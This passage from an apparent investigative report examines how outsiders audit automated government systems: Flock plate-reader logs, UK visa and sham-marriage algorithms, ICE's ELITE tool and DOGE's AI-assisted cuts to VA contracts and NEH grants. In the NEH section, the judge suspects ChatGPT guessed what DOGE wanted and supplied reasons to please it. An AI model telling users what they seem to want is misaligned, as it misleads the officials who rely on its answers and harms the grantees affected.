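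This is easier to fix because reasons are short and repetitive. The model only has to classify each distinct wording once, and a person can then read every wording it flags. To measure what the model missed, the checker needs a separate, larger sample of the wordings it did not flag. Classifying a few words is also easier than judging whether a post is about race, and a stronger model would make fewer mistakes.

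Even a very good model would make some errors, because some of the reasons police enter are ambiguous or uninformative. Buford's school police wrote "RV" for residency verification, which a reader without the context would take to mean a camper van. "HSI assist" refers to Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency that has long pursued drug traffickers but has recently moved most of its staff to deportations, so the entry could refer to either kind of case. Range Media, a newsroom in Spokane, Washington, found reasons that were just a full stop or the number 1.

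### How police and Flock narrowed the logs

Police can defeat this kind of audit by typing less about the reasons for their searches. The ACLU describes an officer on a joint task force with federal agents who texted the group that a colleague had taken away his Flock access, because someone using the colleague's account might have entered "immigration" as the reason. A police intelligence centre in the Houston area told officers to "be as vague as permissible", according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’*.

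Agencies also refuse to release the logs. Five of the cities that UWCHR asked said the log of outside searches wasn't a public record because nobody there had reviewed it. Another said it had never run the report, so no record existed. Anyone with the password could have downloaded the file. Flock's September 2025 guide for agencies suggests they consider blacking out plates, reasons and case numbers, asking requesters to accept a shorter period, and charging a fee up front.

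The argument for secrecy got stronger late that year, when at least four police departments released logs without removing the licence plates and van Pelt made them searchable by plate. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* points out that anyone could then connect a particular car with the reason police gave for searching for it, such as "homicide" or "drug trafficking". The people exposed included crime victims and people whom police had searched for on dubious grounds. EFF and 404 Media had held unredacted logs for months but chose not to publish them.

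Flock's response went well beyond protecting those people. A firm acting for Flock sent takedown demands to the companies hosting van Pelt's site. One of them, Cloudflare, found insufficient evidence of a violation. On 11 December 2025 Flock removed officers' names, plates and vehicle descriptions from the logs of outside searches, including the copies that police can see. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) quotes Langley's promise six months earlier that every search and its reason would be permanently preserved in the audit trail of each agency searched.

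A police chief can no longer see which outside officer searched the town's cameras, or for which car. Hiding the plates only in the public copies would have protected victims just as well. In January 2026 Flock also replaced the free-text reason for a search with a fixed list of reasons. Langley's defence, in a message to police chiefs, was that activists were turning public records into a weapon. Jim Williams, the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, replied that residents asking questions was "democracy in action", and the city cancelled its contract days later.

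The logs still contain the agency, the time, the number of cameras, the case number and the period covered, which outsiders have analysed. In *Disproportionate by Default*, van Pelt calculates that officers retrieved just over 18 days of a car's movements on average. The sheriff's office in Harris County, Texas, went back seven days or more in over half of its welfare checks, which aren't criminal investigations. But a search like the Texas abortion one would now probably appear in the logs as an item from the list.

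### What cities and lawmakers did

The disclosures led Austin, Syracuse, Berkeley and several other cities to cancel or suspend their contracts with Flock by October 2025. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon got the company to block searches of his state's cameras when the logged reason mentioned immigration or abortion, then called the agreement "meaningless" because officers could easily get round the filter. According to Police Magazine, five states had passed laws on plate readers by April 2026. Laws alone may not achieve much, since UWCHR cites research finding that police regularly break those in California, Illinois and Virginia.

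Watford (2026) reports that Flock announced its largest set of changes in August 2026, as politicians of both parties called for new limits. The company now recommends storing plate data for 7 days instead of 30, although existing customers keep their current periods. Cities can choose the offences for which outside agencies may search their cameras, which lets them block immigration searches. By the end of 2026, every police customer must enter case codes and use Audit Assistance, a tool that looks for unusual search patterns. Flock will also automatically suspend users who behave abnormally until an administrator reviews them.

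The sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited Audit Assistance with uncovering three deputies whom his office arrested for allegedly tracking people they had personal relationships with (Kantra, 2026, *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras*). The Washington Post had by then counted nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of misusing the licence-plate cameras, according to FOX 29's *Flock Safety to tighten surveillance rules, audit checks following backlash*.

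An officer who tracks an ex-partner stands out from colleagues, but a tool that compares each search with the agency's usual pattern could well treat Buford's school checks as normal, since the whole department has adopted them. The offence filter has the same weakness as Oregon's, because it depends on the searching officer to name the offence honestly.

Towns that audit their own licence-plate cameras can check only part of how those cameras are used. Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilian auditors, anomaly detection and a public web page about its use of Flock, but none of these covers the thousands of outside agencies that search the town's cameras, according to *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), published by the campaign site DeFlock The USA. Later in October 2026, House Democrats asked ICE to explain how it gets plate-reader data, according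 to the same site's *Congress Presses ICE Over Unchecked ALPR Surveillance* (2026).

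## Immigration: British visa sorting and the American ELITE tool

The plate-reader logs showed that American police were searching cameras for immigration agents, but they didn't cover the software that immigration agencies run themselves. Outsiders have had great trouble studying that software in both Britain and the US. In 2020, after campaigners sued, Britain's Home Office, which runs the immigration system, withdrew a program for sorting visa applications. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) still uses ELITE, a tool that the public knows mostly from a leaked user guide and officers' court testimony.

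### How Britain sorted visa applications

The Home Office used an algorithm called the streaming tool to rate visa applications green, amber or red before officials decided them. Foxglove, a legal non-profit that takes on technology cases, compared green to a fast lane, amber to a slow lane and red to a "full digital pat-down", as quoted by Statewatch.

Outsiders knew little about how the tool rated applications, except that nationality counted. According to Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, the Home Office kept a secret list of suspect nationalities whose applications automatically got a red rating. Officials examined red applications more closely, took longer over them and refused them more often.

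The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaigning charity, asked for a judicial review, with Foxglove as its lawyers. It argued that the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act and irrational, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020). The Home Office defended the tool as a way of allocating applications to staff. Monckton Chambers (2020), whose barristers acted for JCWI, counters that an official who sees a red rating starts out expecting a bad application and tends to find one.

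JCWI also described a feedback loop, in which refusals of people from a listed country became evidence for keeping the country on the list. A hypothetical example shows how this could happen even if applicants from different countries were equally eligible. Countries A and B each send 1,000 applications, of which 100 deserve refusal. Country A is on the list, so officials check its applications closely, catch 80 of the bad ones and wrongly refuse 50 good ones. They check country B's less closely, catch 40 bad ones and wrongly refuse 10 good ones. The refusal rates are 13% for A and 5% for B. If the Home Office bases next year's list on those rates, A stays on it.

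Real differences between countries would also produce unequal refusal rates, so the rates alone can't prove bias. The Home Office could have measured the ratings' effect by having officials decide a random sample of applications without seeing their ratings. The Department for Work and Pensions similarly mixes unflagged claims in with flagged ones.

### A suit that ended before judgment

JCWI wanted the court to declare the tool unlawful and stop its use until the Home Office had reviewed it. Before the court ruled, government lawyers wrote to Foxglove on 3 August 2020 that the Home Office would stop using the tool that Friday. EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications* dates the start of the legal action to October 2017, which would mean the letter came almost three years later.

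The Home Office promised a redesign that would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality. It also promised to assess how any new system would affect equality and privacy, and to disclose the assessments. According to Civil Service World, the lawyers expected the redesign to be finished by the end of October. In the meantime, staff would sort applications by facts about the person, such as previous travel, and not by nationality. The government then invited JCWI to withdraw its claim.

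In Still We Rise's *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020), JCWI said that the decision "effectively concedes the claim" and called the case the first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system in the UK. But the Home Office told the BBC that it did not accept Foxglove's description of the tool as "speedy boarding for white people" and had already been reviewing how the tool worked. Monckton Chambers wrongly called the case the first known successful challenge to such a system anywhere. The Dutch court had struck down the law behind SyRI six months earlier, and the Idaho lawyers had won their ruling in 2016.

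No judge ruled on the case, so it did not settle whether the Home Office may rate people by nationality. British equality law lets ministers authorise immigration officials to treat nationalities differently, so a court might have accepted a list that a minister had properly authorised and still objected to the feedback loop. JCWI got the tool switched off, and the promise to disclose assessments gave campaigners specific documents to ask for. Both were useful, but neither gave later challengers a legal rule to rely on.

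### The sham-marriage tool

The Home Office also uses an algorithm to flag couples who may be marrying only to get around immigration law. It introduced an automated system in 2015 and the present version in April 2019, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021). The present version learned from marriage referrals over a three-year period. If officials were more suspicious of some nationalities in those years, the model may have learned to flag those nationalities more often.

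The Public Law Project, the legal charity that keeps its own register of government tools, got the first documents on the algorithm through records requests and published its findings in February 2021. Its *Written evidence* to Parliament explains them. The tool rates each couple red or green. Couples rated red have to supply more information and often have to attend an interview and accept home visits, and they can't marry if they refuse.

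A chart in the Home Office's equality assessment showed that the tool gave a red rating to 20% to 25% of couples of Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian and Albanian nationality, a higher share than for any other nationality. The Home Office denies that the algorithm uses nationality, according to BBC's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*. Both can be accurate. Amsterdam left nationality out of Smart Check, and the first version was still biased against non-Western applicants.

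Like the published accounts of the welfare ministry's model, the chart doesn't give the share of red ratings that were right, so it can't settle whether the tool is unfair to these four groups. The Public Law Project argues that it is up to the Home Office to justify a system with such unequal results. EIN's *Marriages involving Greeks, Bulgarians, Romanians and Albanians are disproportionately investigated, PLP says* reports that the charity found no public evidence, apart from the tool's own output, that these nationalities are more often involved in sham marriages.

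The charity had asked in November 2020 whether the model used nationality and, if so, which minister had authorised it. The Home Office withheld information under exemptions for preventing crime and for personal data, and the dispute went to the First-tier Tribunal. In early 2023 the tribunal accepted that "there will be some indirect discrimination" in the system, according to the Public Law Project. The tribunal was deciding what the public may see and could not stop the tool. The charity began a separate legal challenge to the algorithm the same month.

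The visa tool was easier to challenge because it used nationality openly. Challengers of the marriage tool have to prove unequal results from a chart, then argue about the justification without seeing the criteria.

### IPIC and the officials who use it

IPIC, short for Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends to Home Office staff which cases to act on. Privacy International, a campaign group, used records requests to get training materials for it. The materials refer to recommendations on the residence rights of EU citizens, the conditions for people on immigration bail, and deportations.

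Privacy International mainly objects to the screen officials use, which requires a written explanation for rejecting a recommendation but none for accepting it. As with Austria's jobseeker scores, officials' power to override the tool weakens a legal challenge, but it adds little protection if they nearly always accept the recommendation. The training materials can't show how often that happens. The most useful figure to obtain would be the share of recommendations that officials overrule, by nationality and type of case.

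The Home Office blacked out parts of the IPIC documents it released. When a requester complained, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) decided that the Home Office was entitled to withhold those parts under an exemption that protects the operation of immigration controls.

Privacy International then took a different route to the same regulator, filing a data protection complaint in August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, which reviews the electronic tagging of migrants. In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, the group says that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review, and that the Home Office doesn't tell them enough to let them object. The group relied on a year of legal research, documents that other organisations had obtained, and evidence from lawyers whose clients were challenging the systems. A complaint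 has an advantage over another records request because the regulator can question the Home Office about passages that the public never sees.

### What ELITE does

Palantir, an American data analytics company, built ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) for ICE. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed the tool to the public in January 2026, drawing on internal ICE material, procurement records and an official's sworn testimony. The site then published a version of the leaked manual in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

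ELITE shows officers a map of potential deportation targets. An officer can open a dossier on each person, which includes a "confidence score" for that person's current address. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, among other sources. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) also lists private data brokers and the open internet as sources.

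A confidence score is a guess about where someone lives. It doesn't show whether the person may lawfully be deported, or which person leaving a building is the one on the map. Suppose a score of 80 meant an 80% chance that the address is right. If ten people with that score were marked at one apartment block, on average eight of them would live there, among perhaps hundreds of neighbours. That would help officers decide where to send a team, but it wouldn't give them grounds to arrest any particular person. For an immigration arrest without a warrant, American law requires an officer to have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the officer can get a warrant.

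### Address data or a targeting tool

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, describes ELITE in much milder terms. Its *AI Use Case Inventory*, a public list that federal law requires, gives ELITE's starting date as 7 June 2025. DHS explains that officers struggled to find addresses in untidy records such as warrants and rap sheets (lists of a person's arrests and convictions). Commercial language models now extract the addresses.

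| | DHS's inventory entry | Leaked material and testimony |
|---|---|---|
| What officers get | Leads with "normalized address data" | A map of people, a dossier on each and a score for the address |
| How they use it | To find leads, which they check before acting | To find areas where many possible targets live |
| How far they can rely on it | Officers validate the output | An officer testified that the leads were generally "not accurate" |

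A memo from the White House budget office sets separate rules for "high-impact" AI uses, those whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memo treats law enforcement uses as high-impact by default, but an agency can decide that a particular use is not. DHS decided that ELITE is not high-impact, on the grounds that the tool produces only address data and that officers make their decisions after a full investigation.

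DHS did not class ELITE as high-impact, so the tool was exempt from rules that would have required the department to test it before use, assess its likely effects, watch for harm, train staff, build in a way to limit damage, and offer people an appeal. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) lists these duties and adds that agencies had to stop using any high-impact system that didn't meet them by 3 April 2026.

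DHS may be right about the language model alone. By its account, the model only pulls addresses out of criminal records, and ordinary software could be drawing the map and calculating the scores. But this defence works only if the memo covers the part of ELITE that reads documents and ignores what officers do with the result. That is hard to accept, because DHS's own entry describes the output as "enriched leads" that officers share to coordinate enforcement operations. Just Security, writing about an earlier inventory, also points out that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, and that DHS has read the phrase narrowly. A map that helps officers decide where to look for people to arrest is surely an important factor in who gets arrested.

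The high-impact label alone wouldn't have guaranteed much. DHS gave that label to Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app. Yet in January 2026 ICE was using the app in the field without a finished impact assessment or any way for people to appeal, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS had filled in most of its missing safeguard entries by July, three months late. ICE also moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot" status, which exempts it from the minimum requirements if the pilot is small and short, and deleted the tool's safeguard entries. Still, an agency that applies the label must publicly commit to tests and appeals, and critics can then check whether they exist.

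Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues doubt that anyone can challenge the classification itself, but they see a possible claim under a federal law on matching records between agencies. If ELITE counts as a "matching program", the agencies need a formal agreement, and the government must notify people and let them correct their records before acting against them. No such agreement is public, but too little is public about ELITE to say whether the law covers it. Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, has sued ICE for records on ELITE and other Palantir tools, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*.

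### Officers under oath in Oregon

The best evidence about how officers use ELITE came from a lawsuit over one woman's detention. ICE arrested the woman, identified as M-J-M-A-, in Woodburn, Oregon, on 30 October 2025. That day, ICE moved her to a detention centre in another state, and her lawyers, from the non-profit Innovation Law Lab, petitioned for her release. ICE let her go within days, but Judge Mustafa Kasubhai kept the case going. He ordered the officers involved in her arrest to appear in person and answer questions, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

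One officer compared the app to Google Maps. He said it showed how many people were living in an area and "what's the likelihood of them actually being there", as The Daily Beast reported. The map marked people with an "immigration nexus". Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* explains that the phrase could cover anyone who had ever dealt with the immigration authorities, including lawful immigrants who had become citizens. Another officer's team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

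The testimony also describes what officers did after using the map. They watched an apartment complex that one of them had called "target rich" in a group chat, and read out licence plates to a colleague, who looked them up. When a man got into a white van whose registered owner was on a target list, they followed it without checking who was driving. An officer photographed M-J-M-A- and ran her face through Mobile Fortify, which returned a "similar person" on the first search and somebody else on the second.

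This shows that ICE used the app to look for places with many possible targets, and DHS's statements about address data don't indicate this. It doesn't prove that ELITE chose the building. The officers had gone there on "intelligence" from their field office, and "target rich" referred to vehicles linked to people with a criminal or immigration record.

In a 27 February 2026 opinion, Kasubhai wrote that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where farm workers lived. He barred ICE from making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the officer first had good reason to think that the particular person was likely to escape, and required a report on such arrests every 30 days. The order does not stop ICE from using ELITE. The government has appealed. It had argued that a January memo from ICE's acting director already fixed the problem by telling officers to record why someone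 might escape. In May a federal judge in Washington, DC, found that the memo defined escape risk improperly, according to Executive Functions' *Immigration & Visa Policy*.

### A false arrest report

Innovation Law Lab soon suspected that ICE wasn't reporting all its warrantless arrests, because the documents it received didn't match what it was hearing from immigrants. At a hearing in September 2026, an officer identified as J.G. described sitting in a Walmart car park and looking up nearby licence plates. One matched someone he believed to be in the country illegally. He got a warrant for the driver, followed the car and arrested both the driver and a passenger. His report stated that he had known the passenger's name and immigration status before the stop, but he admitted on the witness stand that he hadn't (OPB, *Federal judge to decide if ICE violated court order over warrantless arrests*,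 2026).

The government's lawyer called this a simple mistake, but Kasubhai ruled on 2 November that J.G. had lied in an official record and that ICE had broken the February order. He found that ICE had made significantly more arrests without a proper warrant between February and August than the 13 the government had counted. He also noticed nearly identical wording in reports of different arrests. ICE must now give Innovation Law Lab all its arrest documents, along with body-camera footage of arrests from 1 September, according to OPB's *‘This is sloppy work’* (2026).

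*Judge calls for more ICE agents on witness stand* (Rahman, 2026) quotes Kasubhai as writing that written declarations are "insufficient on their own when witnesses are willing to lie". This is a problem for anyone hoping to audit ICE from documents alone, with or without AI. J.G.'s report was complete and consistent, and a program checking it against the rules would have passed it. His lie came out because a lawyer could question him.

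### The SAVE ruling

The challengers to SAVE, a citizenship-checking system, won a broader ruling. DHS had long used SAVE to check immigrants' status, mainly for public benefits. In 2025 the Trump administration added Social Security data and turned it into a tool for checking any American's citizenship, as Joffe-Block (2026) reported in *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*. States could then look for non-citizens on their voter rolls, and they have run more than 67 million registered voters through it, according to Democracy Docket's *In blow to Trump, federal judge blocks DHS from using citizenship database*.

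The League of Women Voters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and several individuals sued in September 2025. In November Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to halt the new system while the case continued, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 22 June 2026 she ruled for the challengers in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). She found that Congress had not given the agencies authority for the overhaul and that they had broken laws on privacy, Social Security records and administrative procedure. Her order set aside the expansion and returned SAVE to its earlier form. The Justice Department said it would keep defending DHS's use of the system.

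Truthdig's *Judge* describes the main evidence of harm, which the government didn't dispute. At least three citizens had temporarily lost their voter registration. In Travis County, Texas, 25% of the people whom SAVE had marked as possible non-citizens had already proved their citizenship. So at most 75% of the people it marked there were non-citizens, and probably fewer, since some of the others may have been citizens who had not yet had to prove it.

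These errors strengthened the case, but the ruling rested on a lack of authority and notice. Federal law requires an agency to publish a notice when it changes a database of personal records, and DHS published its notice in late October 2025, after making the changes and a few days after the first court hearing. The challengers could prove this without seeing any code. ELITE may have a similar legal weakness if health department addresses reached ICE without the required steps. But the public doesn't know which databases supply ELITE or under what agreements, whereas the SAVE challengers knew which data the government had added.

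Voters were also well placed to sue. The main federal privacy law protects citizens and permanent residents but not other immigrants, so voters could sue under it in their own right, without risking detention by ICE for coming forward. Some people on ELITE's map could do the same, since an "immigration nexus" includes naturalised citizens, but they would first have to find out that they are on the map.

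### Tracing arrests from the outside

Civil society groups also use data tools to work out who is helping immigration agents. In Washington State, some police officers illegally tip off ICE and the border agency so that those agencies can make civil immigration arrests. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that has also worked for truth commissions and international tribunals, used data scraping to help identify where this was happening. Scraping means using a program to collect information from many pages or files in a form that people can search and count. Campaigners can then direct their complaints at particular departments, as other researchers in the state did with plate-reader settings.

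The Oregon documents would suit the same approach. A language model could extract the date, place, time of the warrant and stated reason for the stop from each arrest report, and list every arrest that came before its warrant. It could also group reports with nearly identical wording, a similarity Kasubhai noticed by reading them. None of this would expose a well-written lie like J.G.'s, so the lawyers would need to compare the reports with the body-camera footage and what the arrested people remember. The software would be most useful for choosing which footage to watch and which officers to question.

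### Why immigration cases are harder

British agencies can refuse a records request if answering it would harm immigration controls or the prevention of crime. The Home Office has relied on both exemptions, and the welfare ministry also uses the one for crime. American lawyers can get more through a lawsuit, but they can't always share it. The Oregon court let either side label material confidential, which restricts its use to that lawsuit. The officers' testimony about ELITE did reach the public, and the judge quoted some of it in his February opinion.

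Immigration cases leave less time for a challenge than welfare cases. A South African refused a grant can apply again the next month and can still give a sworn statement years later. Someone ICE arrests may be in another state by evening and deported before a court hears the case, which makes them much harder to reach as a witness. M-J-M-A-'s lawyers reached the court on the day of her arrest, but people without a lawyer that quickly may never get a hearing about how officers found them. Visa applicants have a related problem, since most are abroad and may never learn that a rating affected the outcome.

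Many people also have good reason to stay quiet. The Public Law Project (2021) published an appeal for couples who thought that the Home Office had unfairly investigated their marriage. Answering it would have drawn attention to a marriage that officials already doubted. In Oregon, the court papers identify the woman who brought the case only by her initials. Even people who watch immigration agents at work may end up in the agents' files. In October, Kimery (2026) reported in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* on court records from Maine showing that ICE's data on a person can feed border checks.

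Organisations can avoid some of this by suing in their own name, as JCWI and the League of Women Voters did. That works best against a written rule or an unlawful database, where the facts are in official papers. To prove how officers used a tool on the street, lawyers still need testimony from the people the officers stopped. Four men whom ICE had arrested in 2026 testified at the September hearing in Oregon, and without their testimony the judge would have had little besides ICE's own reports.

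## Contracts and grants cut with the help of chatbots

The Department of Homeland Security says the language models in ELITE only extract addresses from records. In early 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office created by President Trump and run at the time by Elon Musk, used similar models to help choose which contracts and grants to cut. One DOGE engineer wrote a script that picked out contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to former members of the armed forces. Two other staffers used ChatGPT on grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the federal agency that funds work in history, literature and related fields. In both cases, outsiders later obtained the prompts and many of the answers.

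### The "munchable" script

In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. ProPublica (2025) reported that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no health care or government experience, joined DOGE on 17 March and finished the first version of his script the next day, using AI to help write the code. The VA says it has 76,000 contracts.

The script put each contract through an OpenAI model twice. The first pass extracted details such as the contract number and total value. The second determined whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Each pass covered only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. OpenAI already had models that could take in more than 50 times as much, according to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for.

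The prompt ranked contracts by how close they were to a patient. It kept contracts for "direct patient care", such as bedside nursing, and for consultants whose work VA staff couldn't do themselves. It marked for cancellation anything that was several layers removed from care, that the VA could easily do in-house, or that had to do with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Lavingia didn't define DEI or explain what made a consultant "necessary". He also asked the model to judge whether prices were reasonable without telling it what the government normally pays.

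ProPublica found that Lavingia's only clarifications in response to earlier errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. He thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that the script wasn't aggressive enough. Correcting only for missed contracts makes a model flag more contracts, including those it should leave alone.

### What ProPublica found

A source inside the upheaval at the VA gave a ProPublica reporter internal documents, including a memo on automating the choice of contracts. The source later supplied the code on an SD card, with a list of contracts the code had flagged. Reporters compared the list with public contracting records, talked to people who knew what the contracts were for, and interviewed Lavingia after DOGE fired him in May, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025). They also showed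 the material to half a dozen experts in AI and government procurement.

Lavingia had posted a version of the script on the code-sharing site GitHub in late March, with Musk's permission, so GIJN is only partly right that the government hadn't disclosed its use of AI. The public script didn't include the list of flagged contracts, so readers could criticise the prompt but couldn't check its results.

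The model had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were in a public database, and anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the repeated number. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected these errors.

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, including those for internet service for VA offices, a core part of the agency's procurement system, and maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model recorded every field for the lift contract as "not found", then labeled the contract "munchable" because it found no evidence of patient care. The script flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that the VA could do the work itself. At the time, the agency had frozen hiring and Trump officials wanted to cut about 80,000 of its jobs.

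VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of them were on the script's list, including contracts to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research and to analyze blood for a VA study. That is about 1% of the list, but the true share could be much higher, since the VA wouldn't give the details even to Congress. The script didn't necessarily cause these cancellations, because DOGE had been choosing VA contracts to cancel before Lavingia arrived. ProPublica's examples also can't be used to work out how often the script was wrong, and some of the other contracts on the list may well have been dispensable.

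The VA defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and said its contracting experts and senior staff check every decision several times. Lavingia also said nobody should simply run his code and follow its output. It's unclear how thorough the checks were. Employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before the script existed, some had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the defence to 255 characters. Senate Democrats called for a federal investigation.

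### A yes-or-no question about humanities grants

DOGE ended more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million, between 1 and 3 April 2025. The NEH had never cancelled so many at once. Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in New York who heard the resulting lawsuits, reconstructs the process in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

NEH staff first rated grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their connection to DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology", which Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. On 12 March two DOGE staffers, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders and soon took over. Both were in their twenties and had never worked on grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrant" and "gay", and put grants under the headings "Craziest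 Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then gave ChatGPT the short spreadsheet description of each grant that NEH staff had rated "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for an answer of fewer than 120 characters that began with yes or no and explained why. He didn't define DEI, and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read any of the grant applications.

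| Project | Answer | ChatGPT's reason, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Yes | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the period |
| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts, 1958–1979 | Yes | Sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity, equity and inclusion |
| An edition of laws inscribed in ancient Rome | Yes | It adds to the understanding of Roman history and law |
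| A study of how the plastics industry influenced city rules | Yes | It describes the industry's effect on waste and building codes |
| Talks on Chinese American war veterans | Yes | It recognises the veterans' contributions |
| War literature for veterans and the public in West Texas | No | It focuses on veterans |

McMahon suspects that ChatGPT guessed what DOGE wanted and supplied reasons to please it. That may be true, but Fox's wording alone could explain many of the answers. Almost any project about people relates to diversity or inclusion "at all", and a model given no definition has little basis for answering no.

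### How the answers reached the termination lists

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into his spreadsheets, under the heading "DEI Rationale", and combined them with the NEH staff's ratings. He sent the result to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, who didn't know that a chatbot had written the explanations. On 1 April McDonald replied that DOGE should let a grant continue if its explanation showed no DEI component, but that the decision was DOGE's. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the advice. DOGE sent the termination letters from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

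About 1,477 grants were on the cancellation lists. DOGE spared only about 40 from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE ended because it identified them as DEI, which leaves roughly 420 ended without that label. McDonald testified that the aim was to "start afresh" after the Biden administration.

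A better model would therefore have saved few grants. According to Cavanaugh, a grant related to DEI couldn't go on the list to keep, but DOGE left most of the others off too. Measuring only how often ChatGPT was right about DEI would not have shown that DOGE was cancelling nearly every grant.

### What the lawsuits uncovered

The grantees knew none of this when they lost their money. The letters said the grants no longer served the agency's needs and the agency was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda". They didn't mention DEI or AI. In May 2025 the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and two other scholarly associations filed one lawsuit, and the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, filed another with individual grantees.

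The government first produced 27 documents and presented them as the complete record. None explained how the grants had been chosen. In December 2025 McMahon ordered it to hand over the rest and allowed discovery, and about 3,700 more documents followed. They included the spreadsheets with ChatGPT's answers. ACLS (2026) has published these alongside NEH staff's ratings, so anyone can compare the two.

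The lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and another senior NEH official under oath. Their testimony showed what they thought of ChatGPT's answers, which the spreadsheets could not. One cancelled grant was for a documentary about the Colfax massacre, in which a white mob in Louisiana killed dozens of Black people in 1873. Fox agreed with ChatGPT that this was DEI, because "it's focused on a singular race". He admitted that he had done nothing to keep ChatGPT's idea of DEI from discriminating by race. McDonald disagreed with that label when shown it. He also rejected others, including one on a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, which ChatGPT had said would promote inclusivity in digitisation.

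ACLS put the depositions on YouTube. Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*, a scornful account of the case, reports that Fox and Cavanaugh could not define DEI in the depositions and objected to the publicity.

Some evidence may be permanently lost. ACLS asked for sanctions over missing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app the officials had used before the cancellations. McMahon assumed for the sake of argument that they had failed to preserve some messages, but refused sanctions because ACLS hadn't shown that the loss harmed its case or that anyone had meant to hide evidence.

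### The ruling of May 2026

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds:

- DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. Congress gave the power to award them to NEH's chair, advised by a council of experts, and gave DOGE none. Trump's orders couldn't create that power, and on paper they only let DOGE advise.
- Cancelling grants because of the views they seemed to express, or because the Biden administration had awarded them, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and political association.
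- Using race, ethnicity, religion, sex and sexual orientation to pick grants violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal treatment. McMahon set the two veterans' projects side by side and concluded that the difference was the veterans' ancestry.

The government had argued that it doesn't have to subsidise every kind of speech and that a new administration may set new priorities. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set priorities for future grants, within the law. But NEH had already awarded these grants, and the law that created it directs it to support work on minority and tribal cultures. DOGE treated that kind of work as a reason to cancel grants.

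The comparison of the two veterans' projects is less rigorous than the Rotterdam tests, because the projects also differed in their activities and in the wording of their descriptions. McMahon didn't need the comparison, though, because she had Fox's search terms and his testimony that he looked for a focus on "any ethnicity, culture, gender".

### Who is responsible for a chatbot's answer

The government also argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government couldn't name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning. McMahon added that lawyers who file court papers with citations invented by AI could also blame the tool, but courts punish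 them anyway.

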